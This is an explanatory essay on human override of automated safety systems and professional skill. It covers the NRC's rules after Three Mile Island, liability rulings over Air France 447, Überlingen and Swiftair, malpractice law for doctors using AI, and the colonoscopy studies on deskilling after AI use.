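The operators were going by the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor that normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. The reactor vessel had no water gauge because it was always full in normal operation. The operators assumed that if the pressurizer had enough water, the core did too. But the stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer. As steam escaped, water surged up into the tank and steam formed elsewhere in the system, so the reading went off the top of the scale while the plant was losing water. The operators also had reason to avoid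 filling the pressurizer completely, since they would have had trouble controlling the pressure without the steam cushion.

The main coolant pumps began to vibrate, and the operators switched them off between 75 and 100 minutes into the accident. The core began to overheat soon afterwards and partly melted. An operator finally closed a backup valve about 2 hours and 20 minutes into the accident. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a campaign group's account, argues that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps on. The NRC also thought that stopping these pumps too soon was a prime cause of the damage. The radiation released had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

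Automatic equipment also contributed to the release. A pump started automatically and moved radioactive water out of the reactor building, and gas from that water was the main source of the radiation that escaped. An instruction never to override automatic actions would also have barred operators from stopping that pump.

Operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had made the same mistake in 1977, stopping emergency water while the pressurizer level was misleadingly high. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, then recommended strict conditions for stopping the pumps, but the company did not pass them on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

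Three months before the accident, the NRC had warned plant owners in *Manual Override (Bypass) of Safety System Actuation Signals* (1978) about a related problem. Operators had overridden the signals that seal the reactor building without realising that this disabled the automatic closing of certain valves.

### How the NRC limited the right to override

The NRC revised its instruction on overrides several times in three weeks. In *IE Bulletin No. 79-05* (1979), issued on 1 April, it asked owners of Babcock & Wilcox plants to ensure that operators did not override automatic safety actions "without sufficient cause". That wording would have done little at Three Mile Island, because the operators there thought they had sufficient cause. Four days later the agency removed the exception. Its first instruction for other pressurised water reactors allowed overrides after a "careful review of plant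 conditions".

The lasting version of the rule appeared on 14 April, in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) for Westinghouse plants and *IE Bulletin No. 79-08* (1979) for boiling water reactors. Operators were not to override a safety system unless keeping it running would make the plant unsafe. A week later, *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) extended this exception to Babcock & Wilcox plants. The NRC gave the example of a threat to the reactor vessel, whose steel can crack if it is cold and under high pressure. British pilots have a similar exception for collision warnings.

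The bulletins also said exactly when operators could stop the high-pressure pumps after low pressure had started them. One of two conditions had to be met:

- Both low-pressure pumps had been running steadily for 20 minutes. At Babcock & Wilcox plants, each also had to deliver more than 1,000 gallons a minute.
- The high-pressure pumps had run for 20 minutes, and the water entering and leaving the reactor was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure. If operators could not keep that margin after stopping the pumps, they had to restart them.

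Six minutes into the accident at Three Mile Island, the pressure had dropped to 1,350 psi, the water was boiling at 584°F, and operators had already stopped one pump. Under the second condition, they would have had to cool the water to 534°F at that pressure and wait out the 20 minutes before stopping any pump.

The NRC also told operators not to base a decision on a single instrument if they could check another. It had found a related problem in the automatic systems at certain Westinghouse plants, where emergency water came on only if both the pressure and the pressurizer level were low. In an accident like the one at Three Mile Island, a misleadingly high level reading could have kept the pumps from starting. The agency told owners to change the systems so that low pressure alone would start the pumps, and told operators to start them by hand if the pressure fell that far.

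A bulletin is not a regulation, so this duty to obey began as guidance that companies wrote into their own procedures, much like the autopilot instruction for high-altitude cruise. But plant owners had to report back to the NRC, in most cases within days. In 1983, the agency also gave operators a wider emergency power. They may depart from a plant's licence conditions if public safety requires it immediately and nothing within those conditions would give adequate protection. A senior operator must approve the departure.

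The NRC reversed some of its 1979 instructions before the year ended. In April it told plants to keep at least some main coolant pumps running, because the core at Three Mile Island had overheated after the operators turned theirs off. Manufacturers then calculated that, with certain small leaks, running the pumps would force out more water. The NRC issued new bulletins instructing operators to switch all of them off immediately.

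By October, the NRC and the manufacturers agreed that this was also too strict, according to the agency's *Summary of Meeting Held on October 12, 1979* (1979). They also agreed that requiring the emergency pumps to run for a fixed 20 minutes was arbitrary and unnecessary. The NRC's staff worried that operators would not trust instructions that looked arbitrary, and wanted the manufacturers and plant owners to endorse the next set. A rule that operators must obey can prevent a known mistake, but the people who write it may be wrong, especially a few weeks after an accident.

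### How long operators have before they must act

Some design rules set a minimum time before a plant may depend on its operators. In Germany, the automatic systems must be able to handle an accident for the first 30 minutes. Under an American standard, ANS-58.8, designers must allow time for operators to work out what has happened and then carry out each action. If an action is needed sooner, it has to be automatic, as Bainbridge wanted for the fastest failures.

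The allowance does not forbid operators from acting sooner, so by itself it would not have kept the emergency pumps running at Three Mile Island. The bulletins, by contrast, required operators to leave the pumps alone for 20 minutes.

When an action leaves operators too little time, engineers can automate it or delay it. Both options came up in the argument over switching off the main coolant pumps. Babcock & Wilcox and Westinghouse each proposed a system that would switch the pumps off automatically. The alternative was for operators to wait until the pressure had fallen further, which would give them longer to judge whether there was a leak. Combustion Engineering, the third manufacturer, wanted an additional delay after that point so that operators could try to recover first.

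As a temporary measure, the NRC also required plants where backup water for the steam generators did not start automatically to post someone to start it promptly. That person had to stay in constant contact with the control room and have no other duties.

### What operators must practise

Automatic protection probably did not erode an existing skill, because power reactors had it from the start and operators had never handled these emergencies without it. But operators still have to recognise when the exception applies by working out the state of a damaged plant from readings that may be wrong, and the law requires them to practise this.

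To get a licence, an operator must pass a written examination and an operating test, which the NRC prepares and grades using the criteria cited in eCFR's *§ 55.40 Implementation*. The licence covers only one facility and lasts six years. eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* sets out what operators at power reactors must do to keep it.

| Requirement | How often |
|---|---|
| Work as an operator | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter |
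| Pass an operating test | Every year |
| Complete a training programme and pass a written examination | At least every two years |
| Rehearse loss of coolant, feedwater or electrical power | Every year |
| Rehearse failures such as a faulty nuclear instrument or automatic control | Every two years |

An operator who misses the minimum number of shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Ordinary shifts help operators keep track of the plant's current state, which Bainbridge thought essential, but they give little practice in handling accidents.

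Operators get that practice mainly from simulators. The NRC made simulator training part of the requalification rules in 1987, according to the Federal Register (1994). Under 10 CFR 55.46, a simulator used for operating tests must respond to the operator's actions as the plant would, both in normal running and in accidents. Many plants have a full-size copy of their own control room. The annual exercises include a scenario in which the reactor water has reached its boiling point, the condition that operators at Three Mile Island failed to recognise.

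The two-year list also includes the failure of a protection channel, so operators practise responding to faults in the protection system they are told to trust. The list allows some flexibility. Senior operators get credit for directing an exercise without touching the controls, and the NRC may let a company replace the list with a programme based on its own analysis of the job.

### How well operators perform

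Requalification pass rates are weak evidence of how operators would handle a real accident. Companies usually write and grade the tests, although the NRC can give its own. Operators also know roughly which accidents the tests may include, so a high pass rate could mean that crews are very good or that the test has become familiar. Pass rates are hard to compare over time because the NRC has changed how it grades mistakes in operating tests to reflect their importance for safety, according to *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026).

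In the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 licensed crews dealt with a leaking steam generator tube in a simulator at Norway's Halden Reactor Project. Crews generally took much longer to isolate the leak when a broken steam pipe and missing radiation readings hid the usual signs. The airline pilots in NASA's simulator also found a misleading display harder to deal with than an obvious fault. The Halden study was designed to test methods of predicting human error and did not compare crews who had practised different amounts, so it cannot show how much the required training helps.

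The NRC credits the changes after Three Mile Island with making American reactors significantly safer. That may well be true, but the agency is judging its own reforms. Plants also got better instruments, more reliable equipment and more inspectors over the same period, so the safety record cannot show how much training helped. A better test would give randomly chosen crews extra practice with unfamiliar faults, then compare them with other crews on an accident neither group had seen.

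### Why few other industries could copy this

The United States has fewer than a hundred power reactors, and their operators do the job full time. In April 1979, the NRC had to contact the owners of only 43 pressurised water reactors, nine of them built by Babcock & Wilcox, according to The Harvard Crimson. A car regulator, by contrast, could not make every driver take an annual test on what to do when stability control fails.

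Staffing is expensive too. A week has 168 hours, so on a 40-hour week a plant needs more than four crews to cover the control room, before counting holidays or simulator training. A plant can afford this because a few people run a very valuable machine and an accident could destroy it. Airlines have the most similar arrangement, with their own compulsory simulator exercises.

Reactor operators also have a fairly stable list of accidents to rehearse. The regulations name 27 exercises, and plants change slowly enough for simulators to keep up. Trainers would find such a list much harder to write for equipment that changes, or fails in new ways, every few months. Bainbridge's point about unforeseen faults still applies to reactors.

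The NRC is now reconsidering these requirements. Its Part 53 rules for new types of reactor became final in March 2026, and it has since proposed more flexible licensing for control-room staff at both existing and new plants (Hale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the final rule for the end of March 2027. Less training may be reasonable for a small reactor that can cool itself for days, but operators at an older plant may still have to decide within minutes whether a safety system is making things worse.

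## Who is held liable when the law requires the machine

American reactor operators must rehearse accidents that most of them will never face. In 2026, French courts convicted two airlines and an aircraft manufacturer of manslaughter, partly because pilots had lacked such training.

Liability can protect human skill where a mandate does not, because a company that may be held liable for its crew's lack of practice has a reason to provide that practice. It can also erode skill by making it risky for a professional to disagree with a machine.

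### The two verdicts on Air France 447

The case took almost 17 years. Investigating judges dropped it in August 2019, the Paris Court of Appeal sent it to trial in May 2021, and the trial court acquitted Air France and Airbus on 17 April 2023, according to the appeal court's chronology (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

The trial judge acquitted both companies of manslaughter but found four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023). Airbus should have had the airspeed probes replaced sooner and pieced together the reports of trouble from different airlines. Air France had failed to refresh its pilots' awareness of earlier incidents. A manslaughter conviction requires certainty that the negligence caused the deaths, and the judge thought the link was only probable. Both companies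 remained responsible for compensation under civil law.

On 21 May 2026 the Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum. *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) sets out the six faults the court found.

| Company | Fault | What the court thought better conduct would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | The cockpit display did not explain the cause of the failure | A general message in the first few seconds would have let the crew respond properly |
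| Airbus | It had not introduced its stall recovery procedure | The crew could have responded properly while the aircraft was still recoverable, at 35,000 feet |
| Airbus | It rated the loss of airspeed readings "major" rather than "hazardous" | European regulators could have ordered new procedures and training, or grounded the aircraft |
| Airbus | It was slow to warn airlines | Airlines could have prepared their pilots |
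| Air France | Its training did not prepare pilots for iced-up probes and the faults that follow | The crew could have dealt with the situation they met |
| Air France | It learned too little from its own crews' incidents in 2008 and 2009 | Pilots would have had the information they needed |

The court called each fault an indirect but certain cause of the deaths. Under French law since 2000, an individual who indirectly causes a death is guilty only if the fault was deliberate or particularly serious, but ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company. Nelson Faria Marinho, who heads a Brazilian association of victims' families and lost his son in the crash, told Newsday (2026) that he wanted to see the executives of the time in prison, but they would have been much harder to convict than a company.

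The court rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors alone caused the crash, saying those errors happened within a longer chain of causes. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen" and said the trial court had overlooked this chain, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). On this reasoning, a pilot's mistake does not excuse a company whose negligence left the pilot unprepared.

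The court also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That goes further than its list of their faults, which were only indirect causes. The direct cause was the crew's handling of the aircraft. The court may have meant only that nobody else bears legal responsibility.

In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL, a party to the case, welcomed the ruling as a finding that the crash was more than an isolated human error. News reports contrasted the ruling with the BEA's accident report, which they said focused mainly on the pilots. The contrast is a little unfair to the BEA, which had also criticised the crew's training.

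The court criticised Air France for not training its crews for a particular failure that was already happening to them. None of the six faults concerns the autopilot rule for high-altitude airspace or a general loss of manual skill. The BEA recommended compulsory practice at high-altitude stalls only after the accident, so an airline could probably have met the 2009 training rules and still have been negligent in the court's view.

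### Where the appeals stand

Airbus (2026) objected that the conviction contradicted the 2019 decision to drop the case, the 2023 acquittal and prosecutors' submissions. Prosecutors concluded at the first trial that they could not establish guilt, but they appealed against the acquittal and asked for the maximum fine at the second trial. Air France said its criminal liability had "previously been ruled out twice", according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

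Airbus and Air France said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews points of law but does not rehear the evidence. Causation is the obvious point to challenge, because both lower courts found negligence but disagreed about whether it had certainly contributed to the deaths. A lawyer for the families said in Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) that a third trial is possible if the court overturns the verdict. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

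The fines equal a few minutes of either company's revenue. If the verdict changes how airlines train pilots, it will probably be because of the damage to the companies' reputations, or because airlines fear larger civil claims.

Four months later, a Paris court convicted a second airline, Spain's Swiftair, over its training. A flight it was operating for Air Algérie had stalled and crashed in Mali in July 2014, killing all 116 people on board. Ice had affected the aircraft while its anti-icing system was off. The captain had not completed an adequate proficiency check, and the crew had not had the refresher flights required after a period of inactivity, according to *Paris court finds Swiftair guilty over 2014 Mali crash that killed 116* (2026), an Al Jazeera report carried in Dominican Republic Post.

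The court held that negligent training had certainly contributed to the accident and imposed the same maximum fine of €225,000. A representative of the families complained in allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) that Swiftair had tried to shift the blame to the pilots, the autopilot and Boeing. Swiftair said it had followed the safety rules and that a Spanish court had already dismissed the case. The company had ten days to appeal.

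The Swiftair judgment holds airlines to a lower standard than the one against Air France. An airline can foresee a conviction if it skips refresher flights that the rules require. Air France could have avoided liability only if its managers had recognized for themselves that the usual training was inadequate.

### The judgments after Überlingen

The Swiss criminal trial over the 2002 Überlingen collision concerned staffing, not the design of the warning system. In September 2007 a district court at Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four employees of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, and acquitted four others. The defendants were managers, technicians and a controller, according to Swissinfo. The court said a second controller on duty could have prevented the collision. Three managers received suspended one-year sentences for leaving one person in charge.

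Reports differ on the fourth sentence, which went to the person responsible for maintenance work on the control equipment that night. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reports a fine of 13,500 Swiss francs and 90 days in jail, whereas Swissinfo mentions only a fine. The jail term is probably a misreading of the fine, because Swiss courts set many fines as a number of daily amounts, and 90 days at 150 francs comes to 13,500.

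Bashkirian Airlines, which operated the Tupolev, sued Germany. In 2006 a regional court in Konstanz ruled that Germany had to compensate the airline, even though the airline's crew had flown against their collision warning. The aircraft had collided in German airspace. The court found that Germany had never validly handed control of that airspace to Skyguide, a private Swiss company, and was therefore liable for Skyguide's mistakes. Germany appealed, and the two sides settled before a higher court ruled.

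Relatives of the Tupolev's passengers sued the makers of the warning system, Honeywell and Aviation Communication & Surveillance Systems, arguing that it was defective and had directly caused the collision. An American court declined to hear the claim because Spain, the flight's destination, had a suitable court. Courts in Barcelona ruled on the claim in 2010 and 2012, and Spain's Supreme Court ruled on it on 13 January 2015.

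The issues listed in Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015) include two defences that any maker of compulsory equipment might try: that the system complied with civil aviation rules and had needed official authorisation, and that air traffic control had also been at fault. The makers appear to have lost. If so, a company can have to pay damages when its device's logic fails, even if the law requires airlines to carry the device and regulators have approved the standard it was built to.

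### Whether meeting a federal standard blocks a lawsuit

American manufacturers have a defence called *preemption*, which can end a case before a jury hears it. People injured by a product usually sue under state law, but federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. A carmaker may therefore argue that a state court cannot punish it for choosing a design that a federal safety standard permitted.

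The argument succeeded in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier sued Honda for not fitting an airbag in the 1987 Accord she was driving when she hit a tree. The federal standard at the time required manufacturers to put airbags or other automatic restraints, such as self-fastening belts, in only 10 per cent of their cars in the first year. By law, meeting a federal vehicle standard does not exempt a company from ordinary liability, but the Supreme Court still rejected her claim by five votes to four.

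The majority found that the Department of Transportation had left manufacturers a choice because it wanted a mixture of devices and a gradual start, partly to learn which worked best and partly to avoid a public backlash. Drivers had already rebelled against a device that kept cars from starting until they fastened their seat belts, and in 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring it. A state rule that every car needed an airbag would have defeated the department's plan.

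*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) limited this defence. Thanh Williamson died in a 1993 Mazda minivan, in a rear aisle seat that had only a lap belt. The federal standard let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for that seat. This time the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the lawsuit. Regulators had left the choice open mainly because the lap-and-shoulder belt was less cost-effective, and they did not particularly want both types on the road. An option in a federal standard therefore blocks a lawsuit only if preserving that choice was an important aim of the regulation.

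Between these two decisions, NHTSA had to explain how its stability control standard affected lawsuits. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, objected in 2007 that the agency had cited *Geier* when it issued the standard. The association read the citation as a claim that the standard barred state lawsuits. In 2008 the agency replied that it had looked for conflicts between the standard and state law and found none. It refused to disavow the citation because a conflict might emerge with experience, and said that courts would have the final word.

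The off switch could plausibly cause such a conflict. Suppose a driver turns stability control off in snow, forgets to turn it back on, and skids on the motorway an hour later. The driver could argue that the system should have come back on by itself once the car picked up speed. The manufacturer would reply that NHTSA had considered requiring this and decided against it.

After *Williamson*, the driver probably has the better argument if the car is an ordinary family model. NHTSA expected most of those to have an earlier return, so requiring one would hardly interfere with the agency's plan. The manufacturer of a sports car would have a stronger case, since the agency had decided against an automatic return because of how enthusiasts might react.

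The American standard for emergency braking is clearer. Once it takes effect, nobody should be able to win damages because a car lacks a dedicated off switch, since the standard prohibits one. A driver whose car braked for no reason could still argue that the manufacturer had tuned the system badly, so the manufacturer could be liable even though the ban had removed the driver's right to override the system.

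### How a court can create a duty to fit

Courts can also require a device that no statute mentions. The classic American example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), named after one of two tugs that were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. A gale off New Jersey sank a barge from each tow. Radio weather bulletins would have warned the crews to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. No law required tugs like these to have one, and few owners supplied them.

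The owners argued that they had followed the industry's usual practice, but Judge Learned Hand held them liable. He wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must decide what care requires.

In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula. A person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

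B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If a radio cost $100 a year and removed a 1 per cent annual risk of losing a $50,000 barge, the expected loss would be $500, and an owner who did without the radio would be negligent.

The effect is much like a duty to fit, but less predictable than a statute. NHTSA could phase in stability control over three years, define the test and permit an off switch, but a judge decides one case after the accident, and other owners have to guess how far the ruling applies to them. The duty also changes as technology improves. A device that was too expensive or unreliable to be compulsory last year may become compulsory this year without a vote by any legislature.

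### When disagreeing with the machine becomes the risk

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue that once a diagnostic system is demonstrably better than doctors, malpractice law will eventually treat its use as part of proper care. At first, a doctor and a machine working together may do better than either alone, because they make different mistakes. As the machine improves, though, its advice becomes harder to reject, because a doctor who overrules it and is wrong has to explain to a court why they ignored the more accurate system.

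Liability can push doctors to defer to the machine even when overruling it would help more patients than it harmed. Suppose a doctor disagrees with the machine in 20 cases out of 1,000 and is right in 12 of them. Overruling the machine each time would help 12 patients and harm 8. The 8 would have a strong claim against the doctor, while the 12 would have no reason to thank anyone, because nothing went wrong. If the doctor defers every time, the 12 suffer, but the doctor can tell a court that the machine had the better record.

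A duty to install the machine would then become a duty to use it and, in practice, to follow its diagnoses. Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals and insurers to ask why they are still paying for the doctor's opinion. If doctors make fewer diagnoses of their own, they lose practice, and newer doctors may never acquire the skill. Medical databases would fill with machine diagnoses, and later machines would learn from them. Eventually few people might be able to tell that the system had gone wrong, and malpractice law would have made medicine less safe.

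Malpractice law, however, usually defers to what competent doctors do, far more than Hand deferred to tug owners. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that this deference encourages caution about AI. A doctor who gives the standard treatment is fairly safe from liability, while one who harms a patient by following a machine's unusual advice is at risk. The pressure that Froomkin and colleagues describe would begin only once using the machine had become standard.

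Courts have occasionally required a precaution before it was standard practice in a profession. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State cited *The T.J. Hooper* when it held eye doctors negligent for not testing a young patient for glaucoma, although specialists did not routinely test people under 40.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how potential jurors might react in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story in which an AI system advised a doctor and the patient came to harm. The advice was either standard or unusual, and the doctor either accepted or rejected it. Participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting standard advice, but rejecting unusual advice in favour of standard care gave the doctor no similar protection.

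Doctors may therefore be less able to rely on standard care than Price and colleagues suggest. However, the participants only read a short story and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors, so the experiment only modestly supports the idea that malpractice law will push doctors to defer to the machine.

Froomkin and colleagues want to change the standard of care to require that doctors take a meaningful part in diagnosis. Such a rule would keep doctors involved, but would not by itself preserve their skill. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that if a hospital uses a system because it detects patterns no human can see, a doctor cannot check its findings by looking harder. In Hand's formula, the burden of checking becomes practically infinite, so a doctor who fails to check is not negligent. Htin would instead ask whether the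 hospital gave the doctor usable information and trained them for the system's failures, which is close to the standard the Paris court applied to Air France.

### The moral crumple zone

In her influential paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. The blame they absorb may protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples include Air France 447 and Three Mile Island. Public accounts of both accidents focused more on the operators' errors than on the design that had made those errors likely.

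The 2026 judgment supports her diagnosis but suggests that the outcome is not inevitable. Both companies blamed the pilots, as the theory would predict, and the court rejected that argument. After the verdict, the president of the French families' association said that the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated". The families and the pilots' union needed 17 years to obtain the conviction, and it is not final.

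Air France 447 is also an imperfect test because the pilots died, so only the companies could be convicted. The pilots also had more control than Elish's definition suggests. Once the autopilot had disconnected, they were flying the aircraft and could have saved it, but they did not understand what it was doing.

Peter Nielsen, the controller on duty, was the person closest to the Überlingen accident. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed Nielsen. More than three years later, the court in Bülach blamed Nielsen's managers for leaving him to work alone.

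The clearest support for Elish comes from a case in which the operator survived. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after failing to classify her correctly. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, had been streaming a television programme. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Htin sees her inattention as the predictable result of asking someone to monitor a mostly reliable machine, much as Bainbridge would have. This makes it harder to justify charging only the driver, though it does not excuse watching television at the wheel.

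These few famous accidents cannot show how courts usually divide blame. They do suggest that the nearest person is most exposed to blame after surviving the accident, and in the years before a court has examined the organisation.

### Britain's protection for the person in the driving seat

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle liability before an accident happens. It lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if the car can drive safely and legally without a human watching. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the *user-in-charge*, is not criminally liable for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light, regulators can fine the company responsible for it under the authorisation, or suspend the authorisation. A 2018 law makes the car's insurer pay anyone who is hurt, and the insurer can then try to recover the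 money from the manufacturer.

The user-in-charge still has to insure the car, wear a seat belt and stay fit to drive. The protection also ends if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in the allotted time. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond, in which time a car at 70 mph travels more than 300 metres. Under the British Act, an authorised car should also cope safely if nobody responds.

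This is much fairer to drivers than expecting them to monitor the car all the time. But a user-in-charge becomes responsible for the driving when the car has met something it cannot handle, perhaps after months of hardly driving. The Act does not require any practice, although airline pilots, who face a similar handover, must train in simulators.

The Act would not have helped the Uber driver either, because it protects only people in authorised vehicles. The safety driver of a prototype and anyone using a driving aid that falls short of self-driving, such as lane keeping with adaptive cruise control, are still legally drivers. The Act makes it an offence to market such an aid in a way likely to make people think it is self-driving, which should mean fewer drivers wrongly believe they can stop watching the road. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full scheme working in the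 second half of 2027.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has changed who pays compensation, and has left criminal responsibility to its member states. Its new product liability directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product whether or not they were careless. The new directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

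People harmed by a complex machine often struggle to prove what went wrong inside it. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Htin writes that courts must also presume that an AI system caused the harm when its complexity makes the cause too hard to explain. For this presumption, the directive also requires the victim to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut it. A probable link was not enough for the French criminal court in 2023, but under the directive it could be enough to make the manufacturer disprove the claim.

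The directive also makes it harder for manufacturers to shift liability onto the person nearest the machine. If a defect and a mistake by someone other than the victim together cause an injury, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim. A patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic system could claim full compensation from its maker, even if a doctor should have noticed the error. The maker might then try to recover some of the money from the doctor under national law. If the victim's own mistake contributed to the injury, as when a driver ignores a warning, a court may reduce or refuse compensation.

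Manufacturers of compulsory equipment have one defence that resembles American preemption. They are not liable if the defect results from complying with a legal requirement. In practice this defence may cover little. A carmaker could use it if a driver crashed because lane keeping had come back on at the start of a trip, as EU law demands. It could not easily use it if the system had steered against a driver crossing a dashed centre line, because the rules require only a warning there.

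## What happens to skill when professionals work with AI

Froomkin and colleagues predicted that AI would erode doctors' skill. Researchers have begun to test whether this happens to professionals by taking AI away from people who have been using it. Some then do worse than before, or worse than people who never had AI. Others show no loss, and some do better.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well doctors search is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. In a trial at these clinics, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

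*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies from roughly the three months before an AI system was introduced with those from the three months after, both sets done without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

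The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the system, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics used the spare capacity to take patients off their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and warning symptoms, but the new patients may have differed in other ways.

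With the system on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before it arrived. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors' own searching had deteriorated by more than the system could make up for. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less careful.

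The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The clinic with the highest starting rate dropped by 12 percentage points. Groups that start unusually high tend to fall back towards the average anyway, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the result.

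### Lost skill or a change of habit

Lack of practice is a poor explanation for the Polish result. The doctors did only 18 per cent fewer colonoscopies without AI in the second period than in the first. For this comparison, the researchers excluded the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the system arrived. Osmani also doubted that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether the doctors had changed their habits instead.

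Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that people who get used to a machine's help may become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking polyps for them. In another, people reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from a computer. If this is what happened in Poland, the doctors had changed their behaviour rather than lost skill, and the change might be easier to reverse.

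In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favourable interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to other things, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel lining. In their view this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the machine is absent or wrong. But the study by Budzyń and colleagues provides no evidence that the doctors turned their attention to anything useful, and it had no data on how long they spent looking.

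In their reply, the researchers compared their result with the loss of manual skill among airline pilots, but said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

### The Norwegian trial that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

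| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the system. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

The trial is larger than the Polish study, but it does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The system had also made little difference to what they found, so they may not have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase an average of about 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

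The two papers, which share a co-author (Yuichi Mori), could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the danger is greatest where AI use is intermittent, for example when a system breaks down for a morning. The two teams also measured different things. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, while the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before. Any loss may therefore have been mostly in spotting small growths.

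Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline. That study has the same problem with ordinary learning, over a longer period. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats findings from before-and-after studies like the Polish one as signals that need testing, not demonstrated effects.

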